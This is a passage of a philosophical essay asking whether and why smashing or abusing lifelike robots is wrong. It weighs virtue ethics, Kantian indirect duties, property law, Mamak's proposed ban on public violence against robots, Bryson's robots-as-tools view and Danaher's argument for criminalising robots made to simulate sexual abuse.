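Under Hursthouse's standard, Martin, Vera and Owen get the same verdict, and they act wrongly only if a virtuous person would spare the robot. Virtuous people sometimes destroy lifelike robots, as Cappuccio and colleagues' blameless worker does. If they might also destroy one for no particular reason, Vera does something permissible from a nasty motive. She would be like the person in Kawall's example who saves a drowning child for the reward, except that nobody gains anything from her act.

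To condemn both Vera and Owen, a qualified-agent theorist needs a reason for sparing the robot that applies whatever the abuser feels. Describing Vera's act more fully, as smashing a robot *in order to enjoy its whimpering*, justifies condemning only her. No virtuous person would do that, but the description doesn't fit Owen, so the verdict would still depend on the abuser's motives.

We can't explain why sparing the robot is right by saying that a virtuous person would spare it. David Copp, David Sobel and Julia Driver have objected that this kind of explanation is backwards. Pulling a drowning man out of a river is right because it saves his life, and virtuous people do it for that reason. Hursthouse can agree, since she doesn't try to define every moral idea in terms of virtue and relies on a prior idea of what truly benefits human beings. But sparing a robot doesn't benefit the robot.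 If it benefits Owen or his family, the reason for sparing it may again hold for some abusers and not for others.

Kawall defends a bolder answer, that an act is right because virtuous people approve of it, even though they approve of it because it saves a life or prevents suffering. He would still have to say what virtuous people would approve of in sparing a robot. The robot's needs would be the obvious candidate if it had any, but appealing to them would make the answer depend on the robot's features again, which was Coeckelbergh's complaint about Sparrow's test for kindness.

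Perhaps the vices themselves supply a reason. Hursthouse thinks people get much of their moral guidance from "v-rules", such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is uncharitable". The encyclopedia entry lists dozens of vices to avoid, and several need no victim. Owen is at least profligate, since he wrecks twelve working machines for nothing. But he would be just as profligate if he smashed twelve toasters. And if he had a robot dog too sturdy for a hammer to dent, he could make it whimper all afternoon without wasting anything.

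A better explanation starts with how a compassionate person responds to the whimpering. She finds it hard to hit something that cowers, and she doesn't first work out whether it can feel. She can set her reluctance aside for a good purpose, as an engineer testing Spot does. Owen has no such purpose, so in his place she would put the hammer down. This explanation doesn't depend on the robot's interests or on what Owen feels.

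This argument may only describe what compassionate people are like. Kawall notes that virtuous people also brush their teeth and pay the correct bus fare, but that this hardly makes brushing one's teeth morally excellent. Similarly, a very compassionate person may be unable to sit through a horror film, but people who enjoy horror films do nothing wrong. So a qualified-agent theorist can fairly say that Owen lacks a response that good people have, but it is much harder to show that he has broken a duty.

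Christine Swanton's target-centred theory leads to a similar result. She holds that each virtue has a target and that a virtuous act hits it. The target of generosity, for example, is sharing time or possessions in ways that benefit others. If the target of compassion is relieving suffering, nobody can hit it by sparing a robot. On the least demanding version of the theory, an act is right as long as it is not "overall vicious", and Owen's act may well pass this test. Vera's act fails even this test if cruelty requires only the enjoyment of apparent pain, as Sparrow thinks.

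### Sparing a dog for the wrong reason

Critics of Kant raised a related problem about animals long before anyone applied it to robots. Even if indirect duties protect animals well enough, they seem to protect them for the wrong reason. People should refrain from kicking a dog because it would hurt the dog. *Kant's Treatment of Animals* argues that animals are objects of direct moral concern insofar as they can suffer, and that any philosophy that conflicts with this sound ordinary view must give way to it.

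*A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) illustrates the problem with a kitten and a teddy bear. If animals matter only because people care about them, then pulling the head off a kitten is no worse than pulling the head off a teddy bear that somebody loves. Kant's worry that cruelty to animals spreads to people would also protect the kitten, but that reason too is about harm to people rather than harm to the kitten.

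Some of Kant's defenders reply that he took animal suffering more seriously than this suggests. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* argues that he built it into the core of his virtue ethics, through the strict duties to oneself that are linked to human dignity. On this reading, a person can't fulfil a duty to herself without paying attention to what the animal feels. That makes Kant's position less callous, because the animal's pain helps determine what she must do. But if she ignores that pain, she still wrongs herself rather than the animal, which is what the critics objected to.

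The objection loses nearly all its force when the victim is a robot that feels nothing. The indirect reason for sparing the kitten seemed wrong because it overlooked a much better one, the kitten's pain. Such a robot has no pain to overlook, and there is no better reason for sparing it. The comparison with a teddy bear is outrageous for a kitten but seems about right for Vera's robot dog.

Another old objection to Kant is stronger when applied to robots. *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* argues that his theory encourages people to exploit an analogy between animals and human beings that Kant himself thought was mistaken. He would have been more consistent if he had advised people not to make the mistake. That would be terrible advice about dogs, because they can suffer as we do. But a robot's whimper is unlike ours, so teaching people not to confuse the two looks like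 a reasonable alternative to teaching them to be gentle with robots.

Flattery could reply that people can't unlearn their reactions to lifelike robots, and Cappuccio and colleagues could reply that people can't do so safely. If either is right, people have a reason to treat robots gently, but only if their reactions are stubborn. This reason doesn't apply to Owen, who doesn't confuse the robot with a dog and has no reaction to unlearn.

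### Compassion without anyone to attend to

Critics of virtue ethics also accuse it of being self-centred. A compassionate person thinks about whoever is suffering, but virtue ethics seems to require her to think about her own character. D'Souza (2018), in *The Self-Absorption Objection and Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*, traces the modern version of this objection to David Solomon in 1988 and quotes Swanton's remark that it "never seems to go away". He takes the objection to target the Aristotelian view that a person's ultimate reason for acting virtuously is her own eudaimonia, or flourishing.

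Michael Stocker pointed out that a hospital patient will be less pleased to see a friend who says he came out of duty or to increase the general happiness. Simon Keller added that she won't be any happier to hear that he came because a virtuous person would, since she wanted him to come for her sake.

Most virtue ethicists answer that he should come for her sake. According to the encyclopedia entry, a virtuous person acts because she believes it will benefit someone or prevent someone's suffering, not because she expects to flourish as a result. Julia Annas describes how people come to act this way. A beginner has to ask herself what a brave person would do, but with experience she stops thinking about bravery and simply sees that people are in danger and need help. Annas also denies that virtue is a means to happiness, since people work out what their happiness consists in only as their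 characters develop.

D'Souza doesn't think this is enough. He accepts that virtuous people usually act with others in mind, but he thinks they remain too self-absorbed if their own flourishing is still the ultimate reason they could give. He recommends that virtue ethicists drop the claim that a virtuous person organises her life around her own good, and give that good no special preference. Um (2023) responds to the charge differently, by treating virtuous activity as a kind of organic unity made up of the agent's virtue and its object. On his account, an exercised virtue has intrinsic value only as part of this whole, so we can't separate the friend's kindness from the patient and admire it by itself.

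These replies all direct attention outwards, to the patient or the people in danger, but if a robot feels nothing, there is nobody there to attend to. Someone who spares one can't reach Annas's later stage, because she can't correctly think that it needs her help. She may say she put the hammer down for the sake of the people she will meet tomorrow. That reason isn't self-centred, but it depends on her treatment of robots carrying over to people. Otherwise, her only reason seems to be that smashing robots is not the sort of thing she does. Cappuccio and colleagues make this focus on the self explicit when they describe robot abuse as a form of self-harm.

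So the charge of self-centredness is more accurate about how we treat robots than about how we treat people, but it is also a weaker objection. Much of what is wrong with the self-absorbed hospital visitor is that he neglects the patient. Nobody is neglected when Vera leaves a robot alone for the sake of her own character, just as nobody is neglected when a man gives up gambling because he dislikes what it is turning him into.

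On Um's account, an act with no real object might seem to be only half of a virtuous activity. But what philosophers call an "intentional object", meaning whatever a thought or feeling is directed at, need not exist. A child can be afraid of a monster under the bed, for example. If an imagined object is enough, the widower who pats a robot dog because he misses his old dog may be engaged in a complete virtuous activity. His kindness would then be directed at his old dog, though, and the robot would just be a way of remembering it.

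### Machines that might have interests

So far we have assumed that the robots feel nothing. Suppose instead that Owen buys an AI companion, and careful people disagree about whether it can suffer.

A duty based on character has an advantage here, because it applies even while the disagreement continues. A hunter who fires into a rustling bush without checking for hikers is reckless even if the bush is empty. In the same way, if Owen knows there is a serious chance that his companion can suffer and swings the hammer anyway to pass the time, he shows a fault that he didn't show with the robot dogs. Slote could object to his indifference, and Hursthouse could say that no virtuous person would take such a risk for so little. Coeckelbergh likewise wants virtue ethicists to allow that they may be wrong about the moral standing of others. He points out that white men in power long claimed to know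 that women, children and people of other races had fewer or different needs.

But Owen is reckless because the companion might be hurt. If he learned for certain that it felt nothing, he would no longer be reckless. The duty is about Owen's character, but the reason for it comes from the companion's possible interests. Virtue ethics also doesn't settle how large a chance of suffering is serious. A practically wise person would be more careful if the chance were thirty per cent than if it were one in a million, and she would need evidence about the machine to know which it was.

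A character-based duty would also fail to cover some of the worst harms to such systems. Kawall imagines a careful doctor who gives an isolated village the best available treatment for a mild disease and permanently injures a hundred people who have an allergy nobody could have known about. Slote's theory seems to make her act admirable because her motives were good, which Kawall finds implausible. Similarly, an engineer might read all the evidence, reasonably conclude that an AI system can't suffer, and run ten thousand copies of it through a test that is agony for them. She has no bad motive, and a virtuous engineer might have done the same. Kawall's fully informed observer would object to the test, but only because the observer would know about the agony.

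People's reactions would be a poor guide to such cases. If a mistreated tablet gets less sympathy than a robot, a system that suffered while sorting invoices on a distant server would probably get even less, and hardly anyone would get a cruel thrill from overworking it. People who learn to be gentle with whatever seems hurt will overlook that system, but they will protect a toy that whimpers convincingly and feels nothing. *Dangerous liaisons* warned against trusting this kind of display.

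Even a kind owner could harm his robot companion without meaning to. He might leave it switched on every night because turning it off feels heartless, when being switched off is the only rest it gets. Gentleness wouldn't correct this mistake. He would have to study the machine, as well as his own habits, to find out what is good or bad for it.

The same is true of the four people with hammers. If their forty-eight robot dogs had been able to suffer all along, Owen's and Tess's would have suffered as much as Vera's, no matter how well Tess's therapy went.

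## Owners, property and the law

The simplest objection to attacking a robot in the street is that it usually belongs to someone else. Courts already act on this objection, and it requires no theory of character or relationships. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with robot abuse, and it doesn't apply to the four people with hammers, who had all bought the robots they smashed.

In Monash Lens, Sparrow discusses a young woman on a night out in Brisbane who saw a robot dog trotting towards her and kicked it in the head. He grants that owners may be dismayed when somebody damages their robots, but points out that the same is true of cars and bicycles. Ownership also can't explain why we might feel disturbed when we see people abuse their own robots.

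Owners can also permit others to abuse their robots. Suppose a man charges strangers five dollars a turn to beat his robot dog while it whimpers. Nobody who pays violates his property rights. He couldn't license strangers to beat a real dog, because he has no right to beat it himself. If the wrong is a violation of property rights, its seriousness also depends on the owner's loss. A careless scratch on an expensive sensor, which may cost him thousands, is then a greater wrong than a vicious kick that leaves no dent.

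Property has one advantage over sympathy, in that it protects a robot whether it looks like a puppy or a filing cabinet.

### Four cases

The table compares property with three other grounds for objecting to what someone does to a robot. "Attachment" means the feelings of people who care about the robot. The relational theories differ, so the last column gives only what they tend to support.

| Case | Property | Other people's attachment | Virtue ethics | Relational ethics |
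| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger damages an owned robot | Wrong, unless the owner agreed to it | Wrong, if the owner or someone else cares about the robot | Wrong, if the stranger acts from cruelty or contempt for the owner | Wrong, if someone has a valuable relationship with the robot |
| An owner beats their own robot in private | Not wrong | Wrong only if someone else is attached to it | Wrong, if the owner enjoys the apparent suffering | Possibly wrong, if the owner has related to it as a companion |
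| An owner beats their own robot in public | Not wrong | Some reason against it, if onlookers are upset | The same as in private, unless the owner also means to upset people | Possibly wrong, especially where people treat such robots as companions |
| Someone wrecks an abandoned robot | Not wrong, if nobody owns it any more | Wrong only if somebody still cares about it | Wrong, if they enjoy the apparent suffering | Hard to condemn, unless the encounter itself creates an obligation |

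The virtue column changes least from row to row because owning a robot doesn't change what a person enjoys. Judgments in this column depend instead on why the person damages the robot, so someone who wrecks an abandoned robot for pleasure may be blameworthy, while someone who takes the same robot apart for its motors may not be.

One person's attachment to an object can conflict with another's property rights. If a father smashes the toy dinosaur his daughter loves, it doesn't matter much to her that he paid for it. Strangers' feelings are a weaker reason not to mistreat a robot. Sparrow thinks he has some reason not to kick a robot dog if doing so would upset other people, but he adds that anything he does may upset someone, including things that are clearly right.

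Abandoned robots are the hardest case for relational ethics. A companion robot left beside the bins may have had ten years of someone's affection, but nobody depends on it now. Gunkel could say that whoever finds it still encounters it as an "other", but it would score near zero on Liu and Wang's measure of how irreplaceable a robot is.

### How far a duty could limit the owner

An owner normally has the right to use a thing, lend it, sell it, switch it off and destroy it. A duty not to abuse robots might restrict some of these rights but not others.

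A virtue-based duty restricts owners very little. It concerns the spirit in which people treat a robot, so an owner may work it all day, switch it off at night and send it for recycling when it breaks, but she may not destroy it for the pleasure of hearing it whimper. She may also sell it, although selling it to someone she knows wants to torture it would help him indulge his cruelty.

The law on animals already combines ownership with limits of this kind. Kamil Mamak, in *Should violence against robots be banned?*, points out that a farmer can be punished for mistreating a cow but is allowed to kill the same cow for meat. Many people find this hard to justify, since the cow loses its life. A similar rule for robots would be less troubling because a robot without feelings loses nothing when its owner scraps it.

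A person's attachment to a robot can also restrict its resale. Suppose a care home owns a Paro that one resident has held every afternoon for two years, and the manager wants to sell it. The resident seems to have some claim on the home, perhaps to a warning or a chance to buy the robot. The home would owe this to her rather than to the robot, and the claim would end if she lost interest in it.

A theory on which people can wrong the robot itself would restrict ownership much more. If a valuable relationship entitles a robot to respect, as Jecker argues, then selling it to a stranger because a newer model has come out looks disrespectful. It is also hard to see how a company could justify selling companions at all. Jecker could answer that respect is compatible with ownership, as it is with pets. But people protect pets from their owners mainly because pets can suffer, so she would need to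 explain what respect requires of the owner of a robot that can't suffer.

### Bryson on robots as owned tools

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson thinks society should prevent such claims from arising. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that having servants is good as long as nobody is dehumanised, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. She thinks it is right for people to own robots, but wrong to let them believe that their robots are persons. In her view, a robot can be abused only in the way a car, a piano or a couch can, when someone damages it wastefully. She notes that people disapprove of taking a sledgehammer to a rare car, but no law forbids it. If a robot were a unique work of art, its owner would have the same obligations as the owner of any other artwork.

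Bryson used "slaves" in the title *Robots should be slaves* to mean "servants you own". In *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) explains that she had assumed everyone agreed people can't be slaves, so she expected the title to make plain that robots aren't people. She later stopped using the phrase in talks because nobody can use the word "slaves" without invoking its human history. In an interview for Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising*, she says some readers thought she meant that robots might be human and that people should treat them badly anyway.

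Bryson's reasons concern human beings. People have limited time and attention for relationships, and she fears that they will spend too much of both on machines that are easier company than other people. She accepts that isolated people may benefit from a robot companion, and she does not want to stop anyone naming or petting one. She also worries that organisations will shift responsibility onto machines. When a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station, for example, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi. It would be much more serious if an army could blame its robots for a killing, because the commanders who sent them would escape responsibility.

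Bryson therefore puts the main duties on builders. They should mass-produce robots, back up their memories elsewhere and avoid human-like bodies where they can, so that nobody hesitates between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire. This is close to Flattery's design principle, though Bryson worries more about wasted attention and misplaced responsibility than about people becoming callous.

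One reply is that ownership can't show that people owe a robot nothing. Aristotle described a slave as a living piece of property, but the owner's legal title didn't make it right to own the slave. A better reason appears in Tampere University's *Should robots be electronic persons or slaves?*, which argues that it makes no sense to owe robots anything because they have no lives that could go better or worse. This reason concerns robots' features, so it would also apply to a robot that nobody owned. Bryson can accept the point, since she wants builders to make sure that robots never have such lives.

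Bryson also relies on the fact that people determine a robot's goals. But as Danaher notes in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, Steve Petersen argues that people could design robots to serve human needs without morally harming them, even if the robots qualified as persons. Bryson thinks owning human clones would permanently damage them because they would inherit apes' trouble with subordination, but a person designed to serve happily might not have that trouble. To reject Petersen's servants, she has to argue either that caring for more persons would burden everyone else or that owning a person is wrong even if the person is content. The second argument is more convincing, but it rests on concern for the robot, which her account was meant to avoid.

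A virtue ethicist can accept all of Bryson's main claims about today's robots and still criticise an owner who enjoys beating one. Such an owner wants the robot because it seems to suffer, so telling him it is a tool gives him no reason to stop. If builders followed Bryson's advice, he would have no such robot to beat, but companies already sell robots that behave like pets and companions. Cappuccio and colleagues' paradox of the human-like tool applies to them.

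Gunkel and Coeckelbergh would object that Bryson settles what robots are before asking how people relate to them. But she also thinks that the way people talk about robots affects how they treat them, which is why she wants the public to be told that robots are machines. If moral standing can grow out of habits and language, as Coeckelbergh thinks, people can also decide not to encourage it for robots. Relational theorists need to explain what would be lost if people made that choice. The loss is obvious for human beings and animals, but a robot that feels nothing is no worse off when treated as a tool.

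### What current law covers

On 24 March 2023, a man at Jewel Changi Airport in Singapore rammed a security robot called Peter with his luggage trolley and knocked it over. Malay Mail's *Jail for Singapore man who rammed trolley into Certis Cisco robot* (2023) reports that the damage came to S$13,080 and that the robot was out of service for 48 days. The man pleaded guilty to mischief, an offence of damaging property that carried up to two years in jail, a fine or both. A psychiatric report found he had been having a schizophrenic episode. The prosecution therefore didn't seek compensation and asked for four weeks in jail instead of the two to three months it would otherwise have proposed. The judge imposed the four weeks.

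The reported facts relevant to the man's sentence concerned him and the owner's loss. Damaging a ticket machine with no human name would presumably have led to the same charge if the repair bill had been the same.

American cases follow a similar pattern. In 2018, a man in Washington used his car to ram a K5, an egg-shaped security robot, and then burgled two buildings. He pleaded guilty to three felonies, according to *Cuffed and Stuffed* (2020) by Knightscope, which makes the K5 and has an interest in publicising such outcomes to deter attacks. Knightscope also reports that a judge in one of its cases ordered the defendant to pay the company $21,968.56. In 2017, police charged a man with prowling and being drunk in public after he allegedly knocked over a K5 outside Knightscope's office, without seriously damaging it, according to Mountain View Voice.

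The law's protection depends heavily on whether the owner complains. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a year in which Americans kicked, tipped and beat delivery robots in several cities, while police made few arrests. A police spokeswoman in Philadelphia said officers don't know about an attack unless somebody reports it. Serve Robotics, a large operator, said in Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) that it doesn't call the police or try to identify the attacker unless there is danger. It does sometimes cooperate with police, and Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA* reports that Serve's footage helped convict two people who had tried to steal one of its robots. An owner who doesn't pursue most attacks hasn't permitted them, but the practical result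 for attackers may be much the same.

Some laws give robots a status that sounds more like a person's. Pennsylvania has classified delivery robots as pedestrians in its Vehicle Code since 2020. Drivers must yield to them at crosswalks, and the robots must yield to people on foot. Such rules set who goes first at a crossing. Like a tram's right of way, they don't imply that people can wrong the machine. Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* reports that Carolyn Marvin learned of the classification after she blocked a delivery robot, refused to move when police told her to, and was cited for disorderly conduct. She told CNN that she had assumed her own rights outranked the robot's.

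Laws against damaging property clearly cover only the stranger among the four cases in the table. An owner who beats his own robot at home does not break these laws. If he does it in the street, he may break general rules about public order, but those rules do not specifically protect robots.

### Mamak's ban on public violence

Mamak wants to fill part of this gap without deciding whether robots have moral standing. He argues that violence against robots in public offends public morality, and that the law should forbid it for the same reason it forbids public nudity. People may go naked, swear and drink at home, but many countries restrict such behaviour in public because it makes witnesses uncomfortable. Mamak thinks people who see someone beat a robot feel a similar discomfort.

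Mamak uses the example of Polish law, which distinguishes crimes from minor offences called contraventions. One contravention is committing an "indecent act" in public, which the Polish Supreme Court defined in 1992 as behaviour that sharply contradicts generally accepted norms and causes widespread disgust, anger and indignation. Mamak would add a contravention for anyone who "publicly treats life-like robots violently". Offenders would get a reprimand or a fine, but no jail time or criminal record. The rule would cover violence that leaves a robot largely undamaged, since property law already deals with destruction. It would exempt accidents, artistic performances and anything done to software without a body.

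Darling proposed protecting social robots. Mamak would instead protect "life-like" ones, because a passer-by can see whether a robot looks like a person or an animal but can't always tell what it is for. Mamak's rule wouldn't cover a sophisticated robot that looks like a stone, because people are unlikely to sympathize with it.

Some critics would rather teach the public that robots can't suffer, but he replies that many people who already know this still dislike watching the violence. He cites an analysis of tweets about hitchBOT, in which people condemned the vandals as immoral, and a survey in which internet users mostly opposed rights for robots but supported protecting them from cruelty. He accepts that researchers should find out what restrictions the public would tolerate before anyone passes such a law.

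A liberal could object that discomfort is too weak a reason to punish people. In John Stuart Mill's tradition, the state may forbid conduct only to prevent harm to others. Joel Feinberg also allowed it to forbid serious offence, but he weighed how intense the offence is, how easily people can avoid it and what value the conduct has. A passer-by who sees somebody kick a robot can usually look away and may soon forget it. Mamak replies that anyone who rejects his ban on these grounds may have to reject bans on public indecency too, but many liberals would willingly reconsider some of those. Spitting and screaming also weaken his argument from the coherence of the legal system, since he admits that they are unpleasant to witness but not widely illegal. He answers that violence against robots is a newer problem that may grow, but this doesn't show that it is worse.

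It is also unclear whether the public shares the norm he wants to enforce. Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming a delivery robot onto the pavement, and their video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", got nearly 2.5 million views. Not all of those viewers necessarily approved, but some people clearly see such attacks as justified. *Robot vandalism a senseless act* examines the destruction of hitchBOT, an attack on a K5 in San Francisco and the burning of Waymo's driverless cars in Los Angeles in 2025, and argues that some robot vandalism is political expression. Vandals in Sheffield, for example, sprayed "off our streets" on two delivery robots, according to Futurism's *Bot Bashing*. Political vandals may still owe the owner for the damage. But Mamak exempts artistic violence and doesn't mention political violence, so a protester who kicked her own robot outside a company's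 headquarters might be fined when an actor would not be.

These delivery robots are also a borderline case under his definition. Serve's machines are boxes on wheels, but they have bright white circles for eyes and human names on their sides. If the eyes make them life-like, the company has gained special protection for its property by choosing that design. Otherwise, the ban doesn't cover the robots that people attack most visibly.

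Mamak's rule would bind owners as well as strangers, so the man who charges five dollars a turn would have to close his stall or move it indoors, where he and his customers could carry on as before. This is consistent with the rule's aim of protecting witnesses, but it would still allow most of what virtue ethicists object to. Mamak also expects that the law might gradually persuade people that robots matter morally, and he recognises that Bryson and others would count this against it. Their objection would be reasonable, because a rule meant to spare people an unpleasant sight would then lead them to believe something about robots that its supporters hadn't tried to establish.

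### Danaher on robots made to simulate rape and child abuse

Danaher's argument reaches into the home. He asks whether the law should criminalise sex with robots that look and act like children, or that signal refusal, even if nobody suffers as a result. He assumes that the robot isn't a person and can't be a victim. He also sets aside any "extrinsic" effects, meaning effects on what the user does to other people. His argument has two premises:

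1. The criminal law can properly regulate wrongful conduct even if it has no extrinsically harmful effects on others. (Moral)
2. Using robots to act out rape or child sexual abuse is wrongful conduct of the relevant kind. (Moral)
3. Therefore, the criminal law can properly regulate such use. (Conclusion)

He supports the first premise with arguments from two legal philosophers, without fully defending either argument. Steven Wall argues that the law may protect people's moral character, because a good life depends on self-respect, which depends on good character. Antony Duff argues that the law may condemn "public wrongs", which are immoral acts, including those done in private, that call for a collective response and deserve public censure.

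Danaher defends the second premise by starting with an easy case, a user who mistakes a robot for a real child. He would be guilty in much the same way as a man whom an English court convicted of an attempted drug offence because he believed the harmless vegetable matter he was carrying was an illegal drug. Most users would know they had bought a robot, however, so Danaher turns to Stephanie Patridge's work on video games. She holds that some images have an "incorrigible social meaning", one that nobody can reasonably deny. In *Custer's Revenge*, a 1982 game, the player directs General Custer to rape a Native American woman tied to a stake. On this view, someone who enjoys the game either desires the real act or is disturbingly insensitive to what the image means in a society with a history of such violence.

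Danaher thinks the argument is stronger for robots, because the user acts with his own body rather than through a character on a screen. He cites an experiment by Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) in which people found it very hard to smash a fake baby's head against a table, even though they knew it was fake. He infers that people who enjoy acting out abuse with a robot either lack this reluctance or have worked to overcome it.

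This evidence doesn't establish what Wall's principle requires. Even if enjoying the robot reveals a bad character, using it may not make that character worse, and a law meant to protect character is justified only if it does. The experiment measured reluctance, not what happens to people who overcome it. Duff's principle avoids this problem because it requires only a wrong that concerns the public. But applying it still requires a reason why society at large should hold someone to account for what he does alone with a machine. Danaher answers that insensitivity to rape or child abuse is a failure to relate properly to other members of society. That is plausible as moral criticism, but many private opinions show the same insensitivity, and liberals don't want to prosecute people for those.

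Danaher sympathizes strongly with the liberal objection. He calls his argument tentative and says readers may come to doubt the theories of criminal law behind it. He also thinks good evidence that such robots reduced real sexual crime would outweigh the case for a ban. He has no direct evidence either way, but research on pornography gives mixed results, and he expects the same of research on robots. In that case, he suggests, the law should err on the side of prohibition, especially of robots that ignore or simulate refusal, because social attitudes to consent are already so poor. This reverses the usual liberal burden of proof, which leaves people free to do something until someone shows that it does harm.

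Enforcing a ban against users would mean finding out what they do in their bedrooms. Danaher replies that internet-connected devices already make surveillance easy and that people may be coming to care less about privacy. This is his weakest reply, since losing some privacy is hardly a reason to give up more. His suggestion to target manufacturers and suppliers is better. He prefers fines, education or therapy to prison for users.

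If Danaher's argument succeeds, it limits ownership more than Mamak's does, because neither privacy nor the owner's consent would be a defence. But it would protect very few robots. Danaher doesn't want to be committed to criminalising people who "kill" robots for fun, and he avoids this by relying on the special social meaning of sexual violence. Patridge's reasoning may also cover racist violence, so Sparrow's man who beats only his black robot butler might be prosecuted, though someone who beat both butlers equally would not be.
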